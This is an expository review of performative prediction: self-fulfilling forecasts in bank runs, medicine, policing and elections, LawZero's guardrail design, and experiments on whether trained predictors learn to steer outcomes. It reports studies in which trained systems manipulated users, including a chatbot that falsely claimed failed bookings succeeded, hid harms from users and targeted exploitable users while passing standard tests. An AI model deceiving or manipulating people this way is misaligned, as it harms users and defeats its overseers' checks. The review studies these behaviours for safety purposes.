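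The slope of f explains the split. Near a fixed point, each month's round multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so forecasts near those points move closer to them every month. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so a small gap grows by more than a fifth each month. A forecast of exactly 60% would stay correct, but an opening forecast of 59.9% ends at 10% and one of 60.1% ends at 90%, so rounding could determine the outcome.

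An ordinary check of the newspaper's accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem while the forecast is rising. The forecast that starts at 65% is never more than 2.2 percentage points below the true chance, and a reader would need about 1,500 similar cases to tell an error of that size from luck.

### Repeated retraining

The newspaper's routine is a simple case of repeated retraining. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, analysed this process and began the machine-learning work on the subject. If the process settles, the result is a performatively stable model.

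Whether republished forecasts settle depends on the feedback. For forecasts of a single event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1 everywhere, there is only one fixed point and republishing always converges to it. If the slope is that small only near a particular fixed point, forecasts that start close enough to that point converge to it. They also prove that gradual updates, where training moves the forecast a little towards the outcomes instead of replacing it, converge near a fixed point if the feedback strength there is below the ratio of the smallest to the largest curvature of the scoring curve G. The quadratic score has the same curvature everywhere, so its ratio is 1.

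Gradual updates can also work where republishing fails. If readers overreact against a forecast, so that near a fixed point of 60% each extra point in the forecast lowers the outcome by 1.5 points, republishing the observed figure moves the forecast from 62% to 57%, then to 64.5% and about 53%, further from 60% each time. A forecaster who moves only a tenth of the way towards each observed figure cuts the distance from 60% by a quarter every round, so the forecast converges on 60%.

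These conditions limit how far the view applies. A smooth response function can have two fixed points only if its slope reaches 1 somewhere between them. In the bank example, the slope is above 1 for every forecast between 30% and about 77%. In the election where voters follow the leader, the slope is 0.2, so every opening poll leads to 52.5%. A pollster without goals can shift that result by half a point, but there is no other result to select.

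Cut-offs can make the response to a forecast steep even when nobody panics. If a lender refuses everyone whose forecast risk is above 20%, an applicant's prospects change abruptly when the forecast crosses that line.

The bank example assumes that depositors react only to the latest forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the standard theory, the world reacts to each model as if that model were the first. Real depositors who had read 65%, 66% and 67% in successive months might react to the trend as well as the latest figure, and the forecast could then climb to 90% much faster.

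### Settling on an answer before release

The same selection can happen inside a system before it releases a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI, trained only on historical records, that chooses the forecast matching its model of the world. Because that model includes the effects of forecasts, choosing 65% changes the probability the system assigns to a run, and it has to adjust the forecast again.

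They treat this as a game with two players. One chooses the forecast p and does best by matching the belief q. The other chooses q and does best by matching f(p), the chance of a run given the forecast. The only equilibria are therefore fixed points, where p = f(p). If the players choose simultaneously, neither accounts for its effect on the other, and the forecast is honest. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the response, it chooses the forecast with the best score, which in this example is a confident prediction of a run.

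Oesterheld and colleagues expect the honest version to be safer because it doesn't choose a fixed point to serve a purpose. The fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts and on details of the search, so the benefit to depositors varies. The best-scoring forecast leads to a run 94.6% of the time. An honest system that starts at 65% leads to a run 90% of the time, which is hardly better, but one that starts at 55% leads to a run only 10% of the time.

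A more important difference is how the predictors respond when people try to change the result. A score-maximiser that can choose freely goes back to predicting a run, but the newspaper that republishes last month's figure doesn't. If its editor prints 50% once, and depositors believe it, later forecasts fall to 10% without further intervention. But this also lets anyone who can influence one forecast choose the outcome. A speculator who would profit from a run only needs to push the opening figure from 59% to 61%.

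The problem remains when a prediction market replaces the single forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight, the market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point, because no trader gains much by moving the price. If there are several fixed points, many small traders with no shared aim may arrive at a bad one.

### What a good record leaves out

Once the newspaper's forecast has reached 90%, its record looks excellent, because about ninety of every hundred banks given that figure suffer runs. Readers can't tell from the record that only ten would have suffered runs if the newspaper had been publishing 10%.

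Regret, a common test of forecasters, has this blind spot. It is the gap between the score the best rival would have earned and the score the forecaster earned. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the rival is scored on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own predictions. They prove that a forecaster's average regret vanishes over time if and only if its average error does. The 90% newspaper therefore has no regret, because no rival could have described those ninety failures better.

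Scoring each rival on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused doesn't solve the problem either. Under the quadratic score, a rival who published 10% would earn 0.82, the same as the newspaper that published 90%. The eighty extra runs don't affect the comparison, because the score measures how well forecasts match events, not how good or bad the events are.

It is also hard in practice to find out whether a better forecast was available. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that engineers can check whether a model is stable using only the data it has produced, but to check that it is performatively optimal, they would need to know what every alternative model would have produced. A developer can therefore collect much evidence that a deployed model is accurate without learning anything about the outcomes that its release ruled out.

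Perdomo's 2025 result further weakens accuracy as a credential. If a forecaster can always pass checks fixed beforehand, whatever the feedback, then passing them is little evidence that the event would have happened anyway. He describes the resulting predictions as often undesirable and sees this as a limitation of the standards earlier writers set. He leaves the question of what would make a social prediction valuable to further work.

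### Accurate models that harm patients

Medicine is the clearest case, because doctors use forecasts to decide treatment and treatment changes survival. In an invented example, a hospital treats two kinds of cancer patient, and a treatment helps one kind much more than the other.

| | Fast-growing tumour | Slow-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Survive if treated | 40% | 60% |
| Survive if untreated | 5% | 50% |

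At first the hospital treats everyone, so a model trained on its records learns to predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% for those with slow-growing ones. The treatment is scarce and gruelling, so the hospital reserves it for patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Patients with slow-growing tumours still get it and still survive 60% of the time. Patients with fast-growing tumours, whom the treatment helped most, no longer get it, and 35 more of every hundred die.

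A common test of medical models measures how often the model ranks a patient who survived above a patient who died, counting ties as half. With equal numbers of the two kinds of patient, the model scored 0.60 before the hospital used it and 0.81 afterwards. The model looks better because the patients it ranked lowest now die far more often.

The hospital's statisticians will notice that the model's predicted survival of 40% for fast-growing tumours is now much too high. If they retrain it on the new records, it predicts 5%. Doctors see 5%, give no treatment, and 5% of the patients survive. The model now ranks patients well and its percentages are exactly right, so further retraining changes nothing, which makes it performatively stable. Since nobody treats these patients any more, new records contain no evidence that treatment would have saved 40% of them.

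Wouter van Amsterdam, Nan van Geloven and colleagues describe a class of models whose use harms a group of patients even though the models still rank patients well, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (*Patterns*, 2025). They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because introducing it can't have changed the outcomes it predicts. In the invented hospital, the model's 40% could have stayed correct only if withholding treatment had made no difference.

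This conclusion implies that a prediction error can be a sign that a model worked. If a school district gives extra help to pupils with a predicted 50% chance of graduating, and 70% of them graduate, the prediction was 20 percentage points too low, but the model served its purpose by identifying pupils to help.

The hospital's rule is to blame for the deaths, not the model, since a doctor who knew both rows of the table would treat the patients with fast-growing tumours first. Conditional forecasts would supply both rows. But if the model gives a single forecast under the hospital's rule, any prediction above 50% for these patients leads to 40% survival and any other prediction leads to 5%, so only a prediction of 5% stays correct after release. Even an honest predictor with no interest in who lives would have to predict 5%, which leaves these patients untreated.

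Sebastian Zezulka and Konstantin Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, argue that assessing fairness requires evaluating the decision instead of the forecast. Their example is an employment office that predicts which people will stay unemployed and offers them places on training programmes. Using Swiss administrative data, they simulated how different versions of the policy would affect the gap in long-term unemployment between men and women. In the simulations, requiring the predictions to satisfy two standard fairness tests made the programmes less effective at both reducing long-term unemployment and narrowing the gap. Their method estimates these effects before the predictor is put into use, so it needs assumptions about what the programmes do for each kind of person.

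### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A forecast can also change the evidence used to check it, even if it doesn't change the underlying event, as in predictive policing. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and a patrol discovers a crime on half the days it spends in either one. By chance, police records show eleven crimes in the first district and ten in the second. If software sends the patrol wherever the records show more crime, it goes to the first district every day. After a hundred days, the records show about 61 crimes there and still ten in the other. The forecast that the first district would have more recorded crime was correct every day, but its accuracy is no evidence that the district had more crime.

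Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied a less extreme version in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, the chance of sending a patrol to a district is proportional to its share of recorded crime, and every crime the patrol discovers adds to that share. If one district has slightly more crime than the other, it eventually receives almost all the patrols, far more than the difference justifies. Reports from residents, which arrive whether or not a patrol is present, weaken the loop but don't remove it. The paper proposes giving less weight to discoveries where patrols already go often, so that the records reflect the true crime rates.

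Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, the best-known American predictive policing product, in April 2020, and its police chief cited the cost. Santa Cruz, California, one of the earliest users, banned predictive policing that June. PredPol's maker, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. These events don't show that a runaway loop operated in either city. Showing that would require comparing patrol records with an independent measure of crime.

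The policing example also shows unusually clearly that a predictor can influence what it predicts without having a goal. The software only counts and compares. A clerk with a pencil could replace it, and the patrols would still go to the same streets.

### Choosing among honest answers

If several forecasts would come true, people could choose between them deliberately. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, using a predictor of fixed points only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. The election has a single fixed point, but the bank has more than one. The hospital has only one, at 5%, and it is terrible. So users need to know the response function and decide which outcomes are acceptable, and they can't get either from the predictor's record.

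In LawZero's design, audited code outside the Predictor makes this choice. The criteria that Bengio and colleagues accept for it include the training objective, calibration on the fixed dataset, the size of the remaining gap between a forecast and its result, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. In the bank example, the gap is zero at both 10% and 90%, so it can't be used to choose between them. Neither can calibration on the fixed dataset if it contains no comparable forecasts. The estimates of harm do differ, so if the designers have named a bank run as the harmful event, the code publishes 10%.

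The rule is an improvement on drift because a regulator can read it, object to it and ask for another, whereas nobody can object to a rounding error they don't know about. But the rule works only as well as its definition of harm. Suppose the bank has made bad property loans and loses more of its depositors' money every month it stays open. Two open and auditable rules could then lead to opposite forecasts. A rule against runs favours the reassuring forecast, which keeps the bank open, while a rule against depositors losing their savings might favour the alarming one.

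Bengio and colleagues say that people must define the harmful event, and they acknowledge leaving open whether designers will choose the right definition. They suggest that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purpose, because it affects the code that releases answers and not the Predictor's training. Keeping the definition out of training guards against the Predictor acquiring a goal, but it does less to protect the depositors, because the code that releases answers determines which forecast they read.

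A safety rule based on avoiding harm also leaves some cases unsettled. If an election has two possible self-fulfilling forecasts, each naming a different winner, the rule provides no way to choose between them unless its designers count one candidate's victory as a harm. They could choose by coin toss, but publishing the chosen forecast would still determine the winner.

Another possible criterion is to publish the fixed point closest to an even chance, because it commits the forecaster to the least about the future. For the bank that is 60%, a poor choice because it makes a run six times as likely as the reassuring forecast does. It is also the only fixed point that repels nearby forecasts, so the forecaster must know the response function almost exactly and keep correcting for every error. Publishing 61% by mistake makes a run 61.2% likely, and a forecaster who kept updating to match the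 observed rate would move towards 90%. A score-maximiser restricted to honest answers wouldn't choose 60% either, since Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, a fixed point lying between others always scores worse than at least one of them.

So somebody must choose the outcome, choose the criterion for selecting it, or accept whatever the starting point produces. This choice matters more as more people rely on the same predictor. Two newspapers with different rules might publish different forecasts whose effects partly cancel out, but a single system that everybody consults would settle every such case in the same direction.

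### Withholding the answer

A forecaster can avoid choosing by staying silent, as LawZero's guardrail does when an answer seems too harmful. The guardrail calculates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with silence, and counts any fall as zero. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Whether the guardrail would block a forecast about the bank depends on how silence affects the chance of a run, which the response function f doesn't specify. The table gives the rise in the log-odds of a run under three assumptions about silence.

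| Chance of a run if the forecaster says nothing | Publish 10% | Publish 60% | Publish 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If depositors stay calm when they hear nothing, a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks both alarming forecasts. If silence would cause a panic, the same guardrail allows a forecast of 90%, because it adds no harm beyond what silence would cause. Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to settings where withholding is the cautious option and little happens by default. They say that other settings need a separate analysis of the threshold.

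A guardrail that withholds dangerous forecasts can itself cause alarm. Suppose the newspaper publishes its forecast every month unless the figure would be dangerous. Readers will soon learn what a missing forecast means, and some will withdraw their money when the newspaper skips a month. This may do more harm than publishing the figure would have done.

Small releases can also add up. In the climb from 65% to 90%, no month raises the log-odds of a run by more than about 0.14. If readers would rely on the previous month's figure when no new one is released, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 approves every forecast along the way, although the total rise is about 1.6. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem, so their safety case also needs a condition on the whole series of releases, which designers must check or assume for each deployment. They mention fixed risk budgets as one possible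 method and leave the details to later work.

Readers could infer nothing from a missing forecast if the newspaper had decided, before looking at any bank's condition, never to forecast bank runs. But they would also lose the forecasts for sound banks, including the 10% that would have kept depositors calm.

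## Whether trained systems learn to steer what they predict

An unpublished forecast can't cause a bank run, but most forecasters publish, and some will be machines that can learn how their readers react. Researchers can train such a machine to see whether it learns to use its influence. If existing predictors don't steer outcomes because their forecasts can't affect those outcomes, steering should appear once the forecasts can. If the reason is instead that training doesn't reward steering, it should appear only where training does. Experiments since 2020 mostly favour the second explanation, but nobody seems to have run one that would settle the question.

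### A prediction task with a loophole

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small task to test whether a learner would influence the numbers it predicts. In each round the learner predicts two numbers and is penalized by the squared error on each. Both numbers are random and average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both if the learner ignores its influence on later rounds. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, and the learner can predict it perfectly.

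If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average loss of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of 1.25 on that number and none on the first. The false prediction reduces the learner's loss, but only a round later.

Ordinary training, which uses each round's error to move the predictions towards that round's outcome, almost never taught the learner to influence its target. The learner's output could change the target, and doing so would have improved its score. It kept predicting values near zero because the updates did not reward it for making the next round easier.

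Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The penalty stayed the same, but large populations with frequent copying often learned to predict above 0.5. A learner that starts predicting above 0.5 by chance has a lower error at the next comparison, so the loop copies it. This is the trial-and-error procedure from the 60% example, and LawZero's rules forbid selecting models this way.

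### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

A second test, which involves no forecasts, shows how hard it is to keep a learner from benefiting from its own influence. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. Always cooperating yields an average of 0 per round, and always defecting yields −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to value only the current round's reward, so it should defect, and they count cooperation as a failure.

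Simple short-sighted learners defected, as intended. Adding population-based training often produced cooperation, even when copying happened every round, so that the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suspect this happens because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, so it tends to start from a better position, and the selection step favors its current policy because of that advantage.

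The same effect appeared in a learner without any outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Because the agent mostly repeats the same action, when it cooperates it usually also receives the reward for having cooperated before. In 10 of 30 runs it settled on cooperating most of the time, and the cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 rounds. But this required a contrived start, in which the agent was given one made-up record of a poor reward for defecting and a favourable first position. Without that start, every agent learned to defect.

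*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, concludes from these results that engineers who want training to ignore later consequences have to check the details of the process. In his example, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the engineers then keep the one that does best in the last game. Even if each update is based on a single game, this selection favors agents whose earlier play prepared them for the last game.

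Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when one makes the next round easier, the next learner gets the benefit. This reduced cheating to about the level of ordinary training in both tests, except that with ten learners and copying every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news recommender

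The third experiment is closer to a real product. Ten types of user visit a news service that offers ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learns from clicks to predict which type the current visitor will choose, and the service puts the predicted type at the top. Users like an article type more after seeing it there. They also come back more often if the top article interests them, and less often if it doesn't. Krueger and colleagues designed the experiment so that every recommender changes its audience, and they wanted to know whether an outer loop would increase the change.

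One experiment used 20 learners in each of 20 trials, with and without a step that copied the most accurate learners every ten rounds. With copying, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed sooner and further, and the mix of users changed sooner. After a few hundred rounds the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

Better predictors put more appealing articles at the top, so some of the extra change could come from skill alone. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Recommenders with copying changed their users less than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. This suggests that only a fairly competent predictor can exploit its influence, so engineers can infer little about a stronger model from a weak one that doesn't steer.

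Context swapping did little to reduce the drift here. The copies of the news service soon had different audiences, so a learner arriving from another copy faced a different task.

The recommender experiment measured changes in users but did not test whether the recommender's predictions differed from its own best estimates of what users would click. In the task with two numbers, a prediction above 0.5 is plainly false, because the true average is zero. But a recommender can put an accurate prediction at the top and still change the reader's taste, just as the honest newspaper changes the chance of a bank run.

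### Putting the influence into the training signal

Hudson's experiments, published with his theory of joint scoring, test the steering term directly. A simulated user chooses among eight actions, each leading to one of eight outcomes with probabilities that depend on eight background variables. A predictor forecasts the outcome of each action, and the user tends to choose the actions with the most favourable forecasts. The training calculation includes the effect of the forecasts on the user's choice, so it rewards the predictor for steering the user towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict.

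A predictor trained alone under this rule became the best of all at forecasting the action the user chose. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off early. The errors reinforced themselves because, once the forecast for an action was badly wrong, the predictor scored better if the user avoided that action. Correcting the forecast lowered its score if the correction made the user more likely to choose the action.

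Hudson compared this with two forms of his zero-sum competition. The rival is a frozen copy that makes identical forecasts in one form, and the same model with different parts switched off in the other, so that the two forecasts differ slightly. Accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising under both forms. The result held when he changed the scoring rule, the number of competitors and the way the user combined their forecasts.

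The frozen copy works for a reason that the two-term formula makes plain. A predictor's expected result is

π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π₈L₈,

where π is the chance that the user picks an action and L is the predictor's lead over its rival on that action. A new forecast can change the leads, which is the accuracy term, or the chances, which is the steering term. Any change in a chance counts only in proportion to the lead it multiplies. Against an identical copy every lead is zero, so the steering term vanishes and the accuracy term remains.

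That is also what a stop-gradient leaves, and Hudson's second experiment found that the two methods behave almost identically. He further trained a model that had already learned to steer, in three ways. One removed the credit for influencing the user's choice, which he likens to training on historical data. The other two were the forms of competition. All three reduced steering, but competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced it fastest and furthest, and it left the user significantly better off than removing the credit did.

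Removing the reward for steering made the model steer less, even though its forecasts could still sway the user. This suggests that the training signal matters more than isolation. Some steering remained, probably because the user rarely picks actions that the model has forecast to turn out badly, so false forecasts about those actions are seldom corrected. Hudson speculates that competing predictors that differ slightly help because the more accurate one gains if the user picks the neglected action.

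Hudson wrote the influence into the training calculation because that is the simplest way to produce steering in a toy. Developers of forecasting systems would rarely do this on purpose. He lists four ways in which steering could arise without it:

- a model that searches for the forecast with the best expected score
- selection among models by results, as in population-based training or commercial competition
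- a model trained only on past events that behaves differently once its forecasts have effects
- training methods that don't calculate gradients at all

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the second. The third is the frozen model of bank runs. Hudson's experiments don't test it because they begin with a model that already steers.

### Systems rewarded for what users do

Most of the evidence on larger systems comes from training that rewards people's reactions rather than accurate forecasts. A system rewarded for each click has an incentive to change people even if it forecasts nothing, so these experiments provide more evidence about influence than about prediction.

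*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a news recommender that can change users' opinions but cannot observe them directly. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but the next political article will appeal only to Alice. Because users' opinions affect its reward, a recommender that plans for long-term engagement can increase that reward by changing them. In the paper's simulation, Q-learning consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then to recommend content that suited their new opinions.

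*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares two simulated recommenders that can influence users in the same way but are trained differently. One maximises engagement at each step, and the other maximises total engagement over a ten-step session. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues measured engagement as users experienced it, and also how well the same content would have suited their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

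| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises each step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises the session | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the session, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead gained about 30% more engagement by changing users' tastes to match what it offered. Judged by users' original tastes, the content had slightly negative value. The recommender that looked only one step ahead shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less.

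Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the table doesn't show how often real recommenders manipulate users. It does show that, with the same users and content, changing the training reward changed the amount of steering severalfold.

### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did something similar with chatbots. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users.

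Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting the model tries to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users tend to rate an honest report of the error badly, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rate the conversation more highly if they try it and enjoy it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In this setting the model changes an event in the user's life because the event affects its reward.

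Williams and colleagues then simulated a therapy setting in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character, encouraged their bad habits, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and for flattering agreement with users showed no difference between this model and the original.

Adding safety examples as a remedy, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Filtering out bad conversations with a second model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the trained model from lying about bookings but taught it to discourage users from booking. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

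The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that the reactions are realistic only for certain minorities of people. They argue that a minority is enough, given the 2% result. They also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, which should favour longer schemes, but training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse.

Ratings from paid raters can cause the same problem. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, traces flattery in language models to these ratings. Paid raters often prefer agreeable answers, so the reward model trained on their ratings learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality. The survey recommends reward models that specifically penalize answers that only repeat the user's views.

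A forecaster rewarded for accuracy gets no reward for pleasing its readers. These chatbots are still relevant because they show that ordinary reinforcement learning can quickly find ways to increase reward by influencing people's behaviour, and can learn to use them only on the people they work on.

### Language models that forecast real events

Language models trained to forecast are the most relevant systems to this question. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train such models on questions about the world whose answers are already known.

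*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic true-or-false questions, each with news articles published before the forecast date. Its best system, which combines seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions. The Brier score is the quadratic penalty averaged over questions, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The system also made a 10% return in simulated bets on Polymarket, a prediction market.

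In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use a proper scoring rule to reward a model once each event has resolved. This training improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, by 27% and halved its calibration error. After training, it forecast better than a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news and asks for answers in words, without a list of options. *AlphaBet* (2026) rebuilds a forecaster of this kind to compare with its own. The rebuilt version trained on 52,183 questions that resolved between August 2025 and February 2026.

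In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model also gathers its own evidence by searching the web while it answers, with filters that hide anything published after the question's cutoff. Training on about 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions under a Brier-score reward improved calibration by 30–40% and cut the average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, the model's error score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is small enough to be luck, but the model cost only about a twentieth as much.

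These projects all aimed to make forecasts more accurate or better calibrated, and none is presented as a study of steering. There seems to be no published test of whether a language model trained to forecast will misreport its forecasts to influence the outcomes it is predicting.

Their training couldn't have rewarded such a misreport in any case, because the events were already over. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which on a finished event can only show which forecasts are accurate.

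A possible exception arises when answers are written in words, because someone or something has to judge whether they match what happened. The model can't affect the event, but it may be able to phrase its answer to win over the judge. Williams and colleagues found that models learn to exploit a lenient judge.

### Training on events that are still open

A developer could run the same training on live questions, publish the forecasts, and reward the model when the events resolve. This would keep the model up to date without changing the reward formula. But the published forecasts would then affect the outcomes, and whether the model learned to steer events would depend on a detail of the method.

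Afifi and colleagues train with GRPO, which draws several answers to the same question and rewards each for beating the group's average. Suppose it draws forecasts of 60% and 70% for the earlier event, which has a 60% chance and a feedback strength of 0.4. If the developer publishes 70%, the true chance rises to 64%. The 70% forecast then earns an expected quadratic score of 0.532 and the 60% forecast earns 0.536, so training favours 60%. Publishing 70% made the event more predictable, but this raised both scores. The group average cancels that shared gain, so it acts much like Hudson's rival.

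The result reverses in a simulator that plays out a separate future for each answer. The 70% forecast scores 0.532 in its own future, while the 60% forecast scores only 0.520 in its own, where the chance stays at 60%. Training would then favour 70%, and further rounds would push the forecast towards 80%. A live system that gives each question a single forecast and compares scores across questions would also reward steering, as would a developer who runs several versions and keeps the one with the best record, as in population-based training. Two developers could therefore use the same model, questions and scoring rule but get different behaviour because they compared answers differently, even if neither had steering in mind when choosing how to compare them.

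### What the comparisons hold fixed

| Experiment | Can the output change what determines the reward? | What training rewards | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, two-number task | Yes, a round later | Accuracy | Selection among learners |
| Krueger and colleagues, news recommender | Yes | Accuracy about clicks | Selection among learners |
| Hudson | Yes, through the user's choice | Accuracy | Credit for influencing the choice; competition |
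| Carroll and colleagues | Yes | Engagement | Looking one step or ten steps ahead |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes | Approval | Share of users who reward harm |
| Forecasters trained on resolved questions | No | Accuracy | Training method and data |

In the first four rows, the researchers changed the training signal but left the path to the target open, and the amount of steering changed. These experiments test the effect of the training signal, though only in toy worlds. The study by Williams and colleagues comes closest to opening and closing the path, since a single model met users it could exploit and users it couldn't, and manipulated only those it could. However, that model was pursuing approval rather than accurate predictions.

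Unlike the manipulative chatbots, the large forecasters are trained for accuracy instead of approval, and on events they can't affect. If their forecasts turn out to be honest, nobody can tell which difference is the reason, as with the weather models. Nobody has trained a language model for accuracy alone on past events and then measured its forecasts where they can change the outcome.

### The missing experiment

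The experiment needs one predictor design, a simulated world with a switch for feedback, and two sources of training data. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which is about detecting feedback by intervening on predictions, gives a precise definition for the switch. In the paper, p\*(x, ŷ) is the probability of the outcome given the facts of the case, x, and the prediction, ŷ. The switch is on if changing ŷ while holding x fixed changes this probability, and off otherwise.

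The response rule has to distinguish three kinds of forecaster: one that ignores its influence, one that accounts for it honestly, and one that steers. The rule in the 60% example doesn't, because the first two make the same forecast. Suppose instead that an event has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast p makes the chance 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.5).

| Published forecast | Behaviour | True chance after publication | Expected quadratic score |
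|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ignores its influence | 63% | 0.532 |
| 64.3% | Honest fixed point | 64.3% | 0.541 |
| 75% | Steers | 67.5% | 0.550 |

With the switch off, all three should forecast 60%. In practice the experimenters would use thousands of events with different starting chances, so that the model couldn't memorise an answer. Knowing the response rule, they could calculate each forecast's misreport exactly, as the gap between the forecast and the chance it produces. They could also calculate how far the forecast moved the event's chance from where an honest forecast would have left it.

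Half the models would train on fixed records of other forecasters' published numbers and the events that followed. Those numbers should include the random variation needed to show how readers respond. The other half would train on the results of their own published forecasts, with a separate group for each method: stop-gradient updates, trial and error on a shared event, trial and error with a separate future for each answer, and selection of the best of several copies. The experimenters would then freeze every model and test it with the switch on and off.

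The deciding test is to train a model on fixed records and then let its forecasts affect the event. If isolation determines whether a model steers, its forecasts should then drift towards 75%. If the training signal does, they should stay near 60% or 64.3%, depending on how well the model has learned its readers' reactions. It would also be worth testing a model trained by trial and error on events its forecasts can't affect, then used on events they can, like the weather model whose owners start asking it about banks.

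A model might also fail to steer because it is weak or has trained too briefly. The experimenters would need a comparison model trained in Hudson's way, with credit for its influence, to show that such a model can learn to steer at all. They would also need to repeat the test at several sizes, since Krueger and colleagues' recommenders exploited their influence only above 60% accuracy. The forecasting groups already have most of what this requires, including the models, the reward and the training code, but they would have to add an environment whose outcomes depend on the forecasts.

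## How strongly forecasts move markets, elections, users and the public

A predictor can steer an outcome only as far as its forecasts move it. At a feedback strength of 0.02, a score-maximiser that forecasts 90% is off by less than one percentage point under the quadratic score, so a system that steers looks almost exactly like one that doesn't. Weather models and eclipse tables are better evidence about predictors in general than their critics allow if most real forecasts have feedback this weak, but worse evidence if feedback is strong where forecasts matter most.

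Measuring feedback strength requires changing only the forecast, whether deliberately or by accident (as with a misprint in an almanac), and recording how much the outcome changes. Most studies do only part of this. A study may vary a forecast at random but measure turnout instead of the election result, or it may track a market after a famous investor speaks but be unable to show how prices would have moved otherwise.

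### Elections

American election forecasts used to give each candidate's expected share of the vote. Sites such as FiveThirtyEight made it common to publish a probability of winning instead. Together, these sites drew about half as much traffic as the *New York Times* on the day before the 2016 election, according to *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020).

Readers interpret a forecast of a candidate's vote share very differently from a forecast of the candidate's chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues asked 4,151 people about an invented Senate race in which a vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the probability expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

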